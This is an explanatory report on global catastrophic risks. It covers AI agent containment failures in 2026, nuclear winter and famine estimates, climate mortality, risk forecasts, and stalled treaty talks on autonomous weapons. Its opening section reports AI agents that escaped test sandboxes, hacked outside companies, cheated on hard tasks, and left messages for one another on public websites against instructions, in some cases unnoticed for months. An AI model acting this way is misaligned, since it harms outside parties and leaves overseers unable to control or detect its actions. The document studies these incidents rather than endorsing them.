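Several incidents in 2026 provide the first practical evidence on whether companies can contain capable AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. In July, OpenAI models meant to be confined to an isolated test environment used a software flaw to reach the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards for the test, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during security tests. Meta reported a similar case in August.

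ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* attributes many of the incidents to human mistakes that left test systems connected to the internet, and to difficult or impossible tasks that led the agents to try to cheat. But some of the agents went well beyond using this accidental access. OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on public websites, against their instructions.

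Detection was also slow. Anthropic used an AI to help search 141,000 records of its tests and found three incidents. It did not find a fourth, which dated from January, until August. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* had warned that models may behave differently in tests, and that governments lack a shared way to recognise a loss of control.

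OpenAI tightened the isolation of its models after July, but in September another model in training got limited access to the internet, and the company paused its most advanced training until October. When OpenAI had its own agents look for weaknesses, they found some in almost every service that still had a connection. It now trains its most advanced models with no live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on isolation alone and cannot yet fully rely on a model's training to prevent harm.

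These agents were a long way from controlling weapons. They broke into websites and company networks, and EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* says Claude affected some US government sites, but none of the agents is known to have reached a weapon. They seem to have been trying to complete their tests, not to hurt anyone, and they ran on computers that their developers could switch off. Of the things RAND's four requirements cover, they showed some ability to break into digital systems and to act without their developers noticing, but no wish to cause extinction, no control of machines that could kill, and no ability to survive without people.

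The incidents are more worrying for what they show about the people in charge. The companies involved employ some of the world's leading AI specialists and knew they were testing models with hacking skills, yet agents still got out, in one case unnoticed for months. An army that used such agents to run its drones would have at least as much trouble containing them. The agents also wouldn't need to break into the weapons, because the army would already have given them access.

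## How do these dangers compare with nuclear war and climate change?

Governments have enough nuclear weapons to kill hundreds of millions of people within days, which no existing drone force could do. Climate change kills more slowly, but it affects every country and will do so for centuries. Considered alone, autonomous drones and attacks on infrastructure look less dangerous than either, and the main forecasts of global catastrophe include no figure for them. But those forecasts mostly treat each danger separately, and technological warfare may do its greatest harm by making nuclear war more likely.

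### The world's nuclear weapons

Nine countries had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). About 9,745 were available for military use, and the rest were retired. Armed forces had deployed 4,012 with missiles and aircraft, and kept 2,100 to 2,200 of those on high alert. SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026) lists 4,400 usable warheads for Russia, 3,700 for the United States and 620 for China. The other six countries have about 1,000 between them.

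The world's total number of nuclear warheads has fallen since the Cold War because Russia and the United States dismantled old warheads faster than anyone deployed new ones. SIPRI expects the total to start rising again. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, though even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of the Russian or American stockpile.

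### From burning cities to famine

The most widely cited estimates of deaths from nuclear war and the famine after it come from the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), who studied wars of six sizes. In the smallest, India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons, each as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, over cities, and the explosions kill 27 million people. In the largest, the United States and its allies fight Russia, the two sides use 4,400 more powerful weapons, and the explosions kill 360 million. Hunger then kills many times more people, including in countries that took no part in the war.

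The famine begins with fires, which each explosion starts both by igniting whatever can burn with its heat and by wrecking buildings with its blast. If enough fires merge, they form a firestorm, in which a column of hot air rises from the city and draws in wind from all sides. Rain soon washes the black soot in the smoke out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, the calm layer above the weather, can stay there for years. Sunlight heats this soot, making it rise further and spread around the world.

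Less sunlight then reaches the ground, so the land cools, rainfall declines and crops fail, an effect known as nuclear winter. Five million tonnes of soot cool the world's cropland by up to 1.5°C in the smallest war, and 150 million tonnes cool it by up to 14.8°C in the largest. The whole planet was about 5°C colder than today in the last ice age. Worldwide calories from the main crops fall by 7% in the smallest war and by about 90% in the worst years of the largest.

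Xia and colleagues took temperature, rain and sunlight from a climate model and used them to simulate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, as well as catches of sea fish. They assumed that all countries stop trading food, that people use up their stores in the first year, and that they eat half of the grain now fed to animals. Within each country,

people fed = the smaller of the population and (calories available per day ÷ 1,911),

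where 1,911 kilocalories is the minimum a person needs each day. Everyone else gets nothing.

| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Size of each (kilotons) | Immediate deaths | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
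| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Every row except the last describes a war between India and Pakistan. The calculation uses 2010 population and farm data. The countries in the study had 6.7 billion people that year, so the largest war would leave about 80% of them without food.

The assumption about trade accounts for many of these deaths, because some countries grow too little to feed themselves even in peacetime. The same method gives about 350 million people without food if trade stopped with no war and no soot, which is more than in the smallest war. With 47 million tonnes of soot, the estimate falls from 2.5 billion deaths to almost none if countries share food equally, waste none of it at home and eat all the grain now fed to animals.

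Countries seem very unlikely to share food fully, because governments usually ban exports when supplies are short. Jehn and colleagues modelled food trade in a nuclear winter and after a worldwide loss of industry, and found that nuclear winter would disrupt trade more. They used a nuclear winter caused by 37 million tonnes of soot because it reduces a typical country's wheat yield about as much as losing industry would. In the model, most countries lost 50% to 100% of their food imports in the nuclear winter, compared with 25% to 50% after the loss of industry. The cold reduces yields most in the big northern exporters, whereas the loss of fuel and fertiliser affects countries more evenly.

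Xia and colleagues also left out some effects that would make the famine worse. Countries under attack would lose factories that make fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, so farmers could face the cold without these supplies. They also left out foods that could reduce the famine, such as more cold-tolerant crops, seaweed, and factory-made food from wood or natural gas. Other researchers, who assume that trade continues and people adapt quickly, think many or even all of the famine deaths could be avoided.

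### How much soot would rise?

Scientists agree much more about what soot in the stratosphere would do than about how much would get there. At the request of Congress, the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the US, reviewed existing research without running new models. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), traces each step from the explosions to the effects on society. It concludes that uncertainty builds up from step to step and is greatest in the steps that involve fires, smoke and human decisions.

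The amount of soot is roughly

soot = area burned × material burned per square metre × share that becomes soot × share that reaches the stratosphere.

Suppose 100 fires each burn 13 square kilometres, about the area burned at Hiroshima, and 2.5% of the material they consume becomes soot. If they consume 150 kilograms of material per square metre and all the soot rises into the stratosphere, 4.9 million tonnes end up there. If they consume only 50 kilograms per square metre and a fifth of the soot rises that far, the total is 0.3 million tonnes, and the world would barely cool. These inputs are illustrative, but researchers disagree by about this much.

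In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. They calculated that fires would produce 3.7 million tonnes of soot but only about 0.2 million would reach the stratosphere. Alan Robock, who worked on the famine estimates, and his colleagues objected that the simulated district resembled an American suburb, which has much less to burn than a crowded South Asian city. A team at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory later found that the result depends heavily on how much burnable material a city contains.

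Real fires provide evidence for both sides. Smoke from huge forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 reached the stratosphere, rose further as sunlight heated it, and circled the world for months. The process therefore works, but those fires put at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, 250 times less than the smallest scenario. In 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells. Some scientists had predicted distant climate effects, but the smoke stayed too low to cause them. Neither forests nor oil wells burn like a city, and the National Academies warn that even past city fires may be a poor guide, because building materials and fire safety have changed.

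Ross (2025) observes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that for four decades university researchers have mostly expected severe cooling after a nuclear war, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests influence their judgement, since severe cooling would make a nuclear first strike suicidal even if the enemy never fired back. That is a good reason for outsiders to check the laboratories' work, but it isn't evidence of how high the smoke would rise. Many researchers on the other side want nuclear disarmament, so they have a stake in the answer too. Ross's more useful complaint is that the laboratories, which have far more money and computing power, do not work with the university teams to settle the question.

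The largest war in the table may also be unrealistically large. It uses 4,400 weapons, more than all the warheads now deployed worldwide. The National Academies propose assuming 2,000 for a major war between great powers, and consider it more likely that a country would use about half its arsenal than all of it. Using fewer weapons would not reduce the cooling proportionally, because once the smoke is thick enough, adding more makes little difference. Many real warheads are also more powerful than 100 kilotons.

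Newer models mostly raise the estimated harm without changing its scale. In 2025 Yuning Shi and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University estimated that the largest war would cut world corn production by 80%. Damage from ultraviolet light, which would increase because hot soot destroys the ozone layer, would bring the loss to 87%. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of additional deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. Those exposed would remain at risk for life, so deaths would continue for a century, and counting these later deaths raises the total more than fivefold. The total is still tiny compared with the number of deaths from famine.

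The United Nations has set up a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war on climate, farming, health and society, according to *Ending Nuclear Weapons Before They End Us* (Abbasi, 2025). The panel's final report, due in 2027, may give a better answer on soot.

Even without soot, a large nuclear war would be a global catastrophe, since the explosions alone could kill far more than a million people in several regions. Collapse is plausible in the countries under attack and, if the higher soot estimates are right, in most of the world. The evidence for extinction is much weaker. In the worst case in the table, about a fifth of humanity would still have food, or some 1.7 billion people at today's population, minus those the explosions kill. Australia could still grow a good deal of wheat, and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries. Humanity would die out only if almost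 all of these survivors died from something the models leave out, such as a long breakdown of order or a second disaster.

### How deadly is climate change?

In November 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme projected that current policies would warm the world by about 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100. If governments kept all their pledges, warming would be 2.3 to 2.5°C. Ten years earlier, many current-policy projections were nearer 4°C. They have fallen partly because solar and wind power became cheaper. The average temperature in 2024 was already more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level.

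Heat killed more than 500,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021, according to figures from the Lancet Countdown, an annual review of climate and health, cited in the Romanian article *Eșecul politicilor climatice afectează direct sănătatea umană*. Wildfire smoke killed a record 154,000 in 2024. Climate change did not cause all of these deaths, since heatwaves and wildfires killed people long before it began. Cold kills several times as many people as heat, so warming will prevent some deaths, mainly in rich northern countries, while causing others in hot and poor ones.

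The economist Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that changes in temperature would cause about 83 million additional deaths by 2100 if the world warmed by 4.1°C, but about nine million at 2.4°C. His calculation largely leaves out floods, crop failure and war. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a panel of 35 members that reported in October 2026, instead counted years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death. Holding warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C would save 1.89 billion of these years, according to *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026). If each death accounted for 30 lost years and illness for none, that would be 63 million deaths, close to the difference of about 74 million between Bressler's two figures.

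Climate change is therefore likely to kill millions of people this century and could kill tens of millions. Whether that makes it a global catastrophe depends on how one reads the definition. A million deaths from heat every two years, spread over several continents, would reach the threshold, but deaths would rise slowly, and societies could adapt in ways they can't adapt to a war.

### Should researchers study the worst cases?

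Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse, and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that scientists had neglected the most extreme outcomes of climate change, and noted that warming of 3°C or more received much less research than its likelihood justified. They proposed studying whether climate change could cause mass extinctions or mass deaths, how it might set off political crises and wars, and how these dangers combine. By 2070, if emissions are high and the population keeps growing, about two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with about 30 million today.

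Kemp and colleagues argued that a small chance of an enormous loss deserves study even if the most likely outcome is milder. They did not predict extinction. They also worried about changes that could speed up warming. In one simulation, low clouds that reflect sunlight break up when carbon dioxide reaches about three times its present level, which adds around 8°C. Existing policies would not bring the world near that level this century.

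Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied that researchers also overstate the danger. Thousands of studies rely on a scenario in which the world burns far more coal than now seems plausible. Both criticisms can be right, because scientists have often studied the physical effects of such high emissions but have done much less research on how 3°C of warming might lead to famine or war.

The chance of extreme warming is small but hard to estimate. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US government, puts the chance of more than 4°C of warming at less than 1%. That estimate is probably somewhat low. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives roughly a 5% chance that the climate responds at least a third more strongly to carbon dioxide than its best estimate. Under current policies, a response that strong would mean about 3.7°C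 of warming by 2100, and higher emissions or carbon released from thawing soil could add more.

Warming of 4°C would be far from enough to cause human extinction. When heat and humidity are high enough, sweat no longer cools the body, and even a healthy person resting in the shade dies within hours. In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated that such conditions would begin to appear in some places at about 7°C of warming. At 11 or 12°C, they would occur where most people now live. Large parts of Canada, Russia and the far south would remain habitable even then, and mammals flourished about 50 million years ago in a world more than 10°C warmer than ours. Warming this severe would also take a century or more, giving people time to move.

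The case for a climate-driven collapse is more serious, because institutions can fail long before a place becomes too hot for the human body. Several bad harvests in one year, a wave of refugees and a dispute over a river could push nuclear-armed neighbours such as India and Pakistan towards war. This argument is hard to test, because droughts and wars have many causes. The evidence points to a slow catastrophe and makes collapse in some countries plausible, but it gives little support to the idea that warming alone could end the human species.

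### What are the chances?

The best-known figures come from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years at one in 1,000 from nuclear war, one in 1,000 from climate change, and one in ten from AI that does not share human aims. By existential catastrophe he means human extinction, a collapse from which humanity could never recover, or a tyranny it could never escape. The figures are his own judgements, informed by research on each danger, and he said they could easily be wrong by a factor of three. In 2024 he wrote that the risk from climate change seemed lower than when he wrote the book and the risk from nuclear war higher, but he gave no new numbers.

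In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Most of the experts specialised in a particular danger, and the superforecasters had an unusually good record of predicting world events. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. The organisers paid for accuracy on questions whose answers would soon be known. On questions about the distant future, they rewarded participants who correctly predicted what others would answer. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

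The experts' median estimates were 8% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and 0.55% for extinction from nuclear war. The superforecasters' were 4% and 0.074%. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe shows roughly how often each group expected a nuclear catastrophe to lead to extinction, which was about one time in 15 for the experts and one in 54 for the superforecasters.

In 2024 the same institute published a survey that asked only about nuclear war. The typical expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045, and the typical superforecaster gave 1%. These are about 0.26% and 0.05% a year if the risk is spread evenly over 20 years.

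| Forecast | Event | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 8% | no headline figure |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 4% | no headline figure |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 0.55% | no headline figure |
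| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.074% | no headline figure |
| Nuclear survey, experts, 2024 | More than ten million deaths by 2045 | 5% | outside the survey |
| Nuclear survey, superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | outside the survey |

Willis and colleagues were more cautious and chose not to focus on probabilities when they reviewed the evidence on AI, asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and giant volcanoes for the Department of Homeland Security. They found that published estimates for nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80%, and noted that the risk can change quickly because it depends on human decisions. They also wrote that severe ecological damage after a nuclear war could cause extinction. In RAND's 2025 study of extinction by AI, researchers examined this possibility in more detail and argued more convincingly that some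 people could be expected to survive even if every warhead were used.

The Lancet Commission named nuclear war and malicious use of AI as possible causes of extinction, but considered both unlikely. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, the commission counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. These incidents show that the danger is real, but estimating its probability from them would require knowing how near each one came to war.

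To compare threats as different as smoking and nuclear war, the Lancet Commission estimated how many years of healthy life each is expected to take from 2025 onwards, counting only the losses that policy could prevent, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports that malicious AI could take about 10.4 billion healthy years by 2100, roughly the same as obesity. Obesity is already harming people in every country, whereas no malicious use of AI has caused a global disaster, and the forecasters the commission consulted disagreed widely about the risk. An average of this kind can hide the difference between a certain loss and a small chance of everyone dying. If everyone alive died and each person lost 40 healthy years, a 3% chance of that would produce about the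 same total as obesity.

### Why the forecasts differ

Some of the disagreement arises because people were asked about different events. A nuclear war could kill ten million people without killing a tenth of humanity, and Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes outcomes in which billions survive. The forecasts also differ in length, with one to 2100 covering almost four times as many years as one to 2045.

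The two groups also reason differently. Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, and no war has come close to causing extinction. Experts reason more from how a disaster might unfold, which is useful for events without precedent, but people often choose to study a danger because they already fear it. Discussion during the tournament hardly narrowed the gap between their estimates. The institute later checked the questions whose answers were known by 2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate, though both had underestimated progress in AI. Their records therefore don't show which group to believe about 2100.

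People are also bad at judging tiny probabilities. In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, estimates of the chance of extinction fell by several orders of magnitude when people answered in odds and saw examples of other rare events. An expert who answers 0.5% may strongly believe that extinction is unlikely but have no good reason to choose that number over 0.05%.

In a United Nations survey conducted between February and April 2026, about 1,300 people from governments, business, universities and other organisations rated 28 global risks. *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that 76% of them expected a large-scale war to affect a significant share of humanity within seven years, and 36% expected this within a year. They still ranked failure to act on climate change as the most important risk overall. The survey measures how worried people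 are, and many of them may have been thinking of wars already under way.

None of these sources gives a separate probability for drone swarms or attacks on infrastructure. Willis and colleagues mention that AI might damage critical infrastructure, but they don't estimate how likely this is. The closest of the commission's 17 threats is conventional conflict, which Business Today's *Humanity's 2100 survival warning* describes as covering deaths in war and the loss of food, water and medical care. The only number for drones alone is Turchin's rough guess of 1%.

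Jehn and colleagues come closer to a figure for infrastructure loss. They cite an 80% chance that several farming regions will fail together this century and cut world harvests by at least 10%. When they add nuclear war, infrastructure loss and other disasters, the chance that at least one will happen rises above 90%. If the causes are independent, the additional disasters must have a combined chance of at least 50%, because

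1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9.

But this total includes solar storms and pandemics as well as war, and they call the numbers highly uncertain. No part of it should be read as the risk from cyberattacks or missiles. Forecasters often count these attacks under war or AI, or have never been asked about them, so the lack of a separate figure doesn't mean that experts consider them harmless.

### The four dangers side by side

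The table compares the four dangers as of late 2026. The death tolls are plausible ranges for a severe event, not forecasts.

| Danger | Speed | Reach | Plausible deaths | Route to extinction | Reversibility | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone swarms | Minutes to weeks | A city or region | Thousands to hundreds of thousands; millions if a state built enough | Tens of billions of drones, or machines that hunt survivors for decades | Attacks end when drones run out, unless someone replaces them | Poor: much data on piloted drones, very little on autonomous ones |
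| Loss of infrastructure | Hours for the power, days for water, months for food | Usually one country; worldwide only if many separate grids fail | Up to about 100,000 in a country like Iraq; hundreds of millions or more worldwide | None that is convincing, since many farmers could still grow food | Months to years for one country; perhaps decades worldwide | Fair for one country, poor for the world |
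| Nuclear war | Hours for the explosions, one to two years for famine | Worldwide if enough soot rises | 27 million to 360 million at once; up to about five billion from famine | Extreme cooling, followed by the death of nearly all survivors from other causes | Most cooling fades in about ten years | Good for the explosions, disputed for the soot |
| Climate change | Decades to centuries | Worldwide, worst in hot and poor countries | Millions to tens of millions this century | Warming far beyond current projections | Centuries or longer without removing carbon dioxide | Good for the next few decades, poor for extremes |

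Nuclear war has by far the highest plausible death toll, and it needs no new technology. A worldwide loss of infrastructure could come closest to that toll, but nobody has shown how an attack short of a large nuclear war would cause one. Drones rank lowest in deaths and reach, although their ranking could change faster than the others because factories can expand within a few years. Climate change is the least reversible of these dangers. A drone attack can end the same day, but a government that cut all emissions tomorrow would not cool the planet.

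### How one danger raises another

A table like this can mislead because it counts each death only once, under the event that directly causes it. If a drone attack on a radar started a nuclear war, all the deaths would appear under nuclear war, and drones would still look almost harmless. Similarly, if a drought led to a war, the deaths in that war would not appear under climate change. Anyone who used the table to decide where to spend money might overlook the cheapest way to prevent the largest disaster.

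The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes the problem for AI with a formula that security planners often use:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

AI could make attackers more capable, add weak points to complex systems, and leave defenders less time to limit the damage. If each effect alone raised the risk by 10%, together they would raise it by about 33%, because 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.33. Experts on hackers, power grids and emergency planning might each report only a small change in their own field.

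Ord similarly calls war between great powers a risk factor, meaning something that makes other catastrophes more likely even if it would not destroy humanity itself. He estimated that it adds more than one percentage point to total existential risk over the next century. That is over ten times his figure for nuclear war alone, because a great-power war could also lead countries to build engineered diseases or rush the development of dangerous AI.

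The effect of a risk factor builds up over time. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% every year, and technological warfare raises it by a tenth, to 1.1%. Both inputs are illustrative. If the chance stays the same each year, then

chance of at least one nuclear war in *t* years = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ,

where *p* is the yearly chance. Over 50 years, 1% a year gives 39.5% and 1.1% gives 42.5%. Technological warfare would therefore add three percentage points, or about one nuclear war in every 34 such half-centuries.

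That added risk of nuclear war could easily matter more than anything drones do directly. If the war killed 27 million people immediately, as in the smallest scenario Xia and colleagues studied, a three-percentage-point increase in risk would mean about 800,000 additional deaths on average. If it killed 360 million immediately, the same increase would mean about 11 million. Neither estimate includes deaths from famine. A drone attack that killed a million people would need an 80% chance of happening in the same 50 years to match even the lower estimate.

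The starting value of 1% a year is higher than the forecasts in the 2024 nuclear survey, though those forecasts covered only wars with more than ten million deaths. If the starting value were 0.25%, close to the experts' view, raising it by a tenth would add 1.1 percentage points to the risk over 50 years instead of three. The result also depends on how long the increase lasts. Governments might learn to manage the new weapons within a decade, as the United States and the Soviet Union learned from the Cuban missile crisis to keep a direct line open between their capitals.

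Nobody has measured the increase of a tenth, and technological warfare might instead make nuclear war less likely. Governments have tended to show restraint after losing an uncrewed drone, and cheap defensive weapons might discourage invasions that could otherwise lead to nuclear threats. If technological warfare lowered the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1% to 0.9%, the risk over 50 years would fall by about three percentage points, to 36.4%. Its effect on the chance of nuclear war is therefore worth more study than the number of people a swarm could kill.

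## What rules limit these weapons and attacks, and what else could reduce the danger?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though the ordinary laws of war apply to them. Most of the states that met in Geneva in November 2026 wanted to negotiate a binding treaty, but the meeting ended with two more years of work on a text that may not be binding. Even a strong treaty would do little to protect power grids or keep a crisis from turning nuclear. Those dangers call for other measures, some of which governments could take without the consent of others.

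### What the law already requires

The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, require attackers to distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians and their property. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, such as checking the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties in detail. The United States, Israel, Iran and Turkey never ratified it, but the basic duties still bind them as customary law.

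Distinction is hardest for a machine where civilians greatly outnumber soldiers. Suppose a drone's software recognises 95% of soldiers and mistakes only 1% of civilians for soldiers. In a nearly evacuated village with 100 soldiers and 100 civilians, it would pick out 95 soldiers and one civilian. In a town with the same number of soldiers but 10,000 civilians, it would pick out 100 civilians along with the 95 soldiers. These figures are invented, but they show why good results on a test range can't make a weapon lawful everywhere. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, sees an incredibly high risk that such systems will misidentify targets, because they don't understand context as people do.

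Proportionality depends on a target's military value at the time of the attack. A bridge may matter a great deal until the enemy has crossed it and not at all afterwards. A commander who launches an autonomous drone has to judge this value in advance, and if the drone has no radio link, nobody can call it off when a school bus arrives. The law does not forbid such a weapon outright. A commander can comply by limiting the drone to a small area and a short time, so that little is likely to change after launch. Complying would be very hard if the drone waited in a city for days.

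The 1977 protocol gives special protection to things civilians need to survive. It lists food, crops, livestock and drinking-water works, but not power stations. A desalination plant in the Gulf therefore has clearer protection than the power station it depends on. Many power stations also supply barracks or arms factories, which can make the stations lawful targets. An attack on one must still be proportionate, but lawyers disagree about how far ahead an attacker must look when weighing civilian harm. If only deaths in the explosion count, almost any strike on a power station is lawful, but the bombing of Iraq's grid in 1991 becomes much harder to defend if deaths from dirty water over the following months count too.

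In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian military leaders over strikes on Ukraine's grid in the winter of 2022–23. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive, even at sites that might have been military targets. Russia rejects the court's authority and has kept attacking the grid. Cheap drones complicate such cases further, because each strike may do little harm even when thousands of them together leave a city without heat.

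### How the Geneva talks ended

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames years of stalemate on states that abused this rule, and in 2025 the organisation named India, Israel, Russia and the United States. The convention can still produce binding law. In 2003 its parties adopted a protocol on clearing explosives left behind by wars, about a year after deciding to negotiate it.

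On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on a report that could form the basis of a treaty. It affirms that the use of autonomous weapons requires control and human judgement, and that a machine cannot take over human responsibility. But the group had to drop many provisions to reach consensus. At a later meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Brazil and Ireland regretted the loss of requirements that the weapons be reliable and predictable and that investigators be able to trace what they did. RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений* (2026) reports that American and Russian delegates also removed a requirement that a person check targets preselected by AI.

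An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), would have prohibited states from making, buying or stockpiling autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law, except for a few kept for training and developing defences. Brazil complained that the final report had weakened the draft's prohibitions.

In October, 163 states voted at the United Nations for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea had voted against a milder resolution in December 2024. The majority has stayed about the same size, but opposition has grown among the states that build these weapons.

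The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding treaty and wanted it finished within a year. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to the role of observers, such as the European Union and campaign groups, and much of the week's work moved to closed meetings. Yeni Şafak reports that some delegations also refused to accept the word "negotiate".

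Early on 21 November, the conference agreed that the experts would spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an instrument. In 2028 they will recommend its legal form, according to Anews. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes one critic as saying this pushes "the can down the road for two more years". That is slightly unfair, because the experts' previous task was only to list elements of an instrument and they must now write one. But the consensus rule still applies, so any state that opposed a binding treaty in 2026 can block one in 2028.

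### Who opposed a binding treaty?

News reports disagree about several countries. The table relies mainly on their own statements in September and on the October vote.

| Participant | October vote | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against | Sees no convincing case for new restrictions and wants each state to decide how people control its weapons |
| United States | Against | Prefers non-binding guidelines, written over five years |
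| Israel | Against | Willing to keep talking, but has not called for negotiations |
| China | Abstained | Supports developing rules within the convention, on terms that every state accepts |
| Ukraine | Not among the five opponents | Reportedly supports a new protocol or would accept one |
| Red Cross | No vote | Wants a binding treaty, with bans on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people |

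Ukraine did not speak in the September debate, so the evidence for its position comes from accounts of a *Guardian* report, including one by the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* draws on the same report and lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as opponents of binding rules. IBTimes UK, citing NPR, instead lists France and Germany among the states demanding a strict timetable for such rules.

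In September, France said the experts could receive a mandate to negotiate, but that it would accept a compromise. It later sought support for a mixture of binding and non-binding rules, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Neither account describes that position well. Germany and Britain asked for a new mandate without saying it should lead to a binding treaty. Turkey's opposition was the clearest. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said on 4 September that the experts' work should not become the basis of a binding instrument.

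It is also unclear how responsible Russia was for the failure. An anonymous diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, replied that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. Meyer seems closer to the truth, because although the United States behaved more constructively at the talks, it had voted against negotiations a month earlier and proposed a process that would last until about 2031.

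### What Washington and Beijing say about human control

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and senior officials must review most new systems. In June 2026 President Trump ordered faster adoption of military AI (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). The order gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. In September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the country's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

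The Pentagon had already revised its guidance on choosing targets in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that in the new text, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, which doesn't contradict guidance about a possible future. Still, a national policy can do little to reassure a rival, because the department that wrote it can change it without telling anyone.

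China has said it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but in 2018 it defined them as machines that nobody could stop once they had started. Hardly any army would want such a machine, so the ban would restrict China very little. A French researcher quoted by The Straits Times calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

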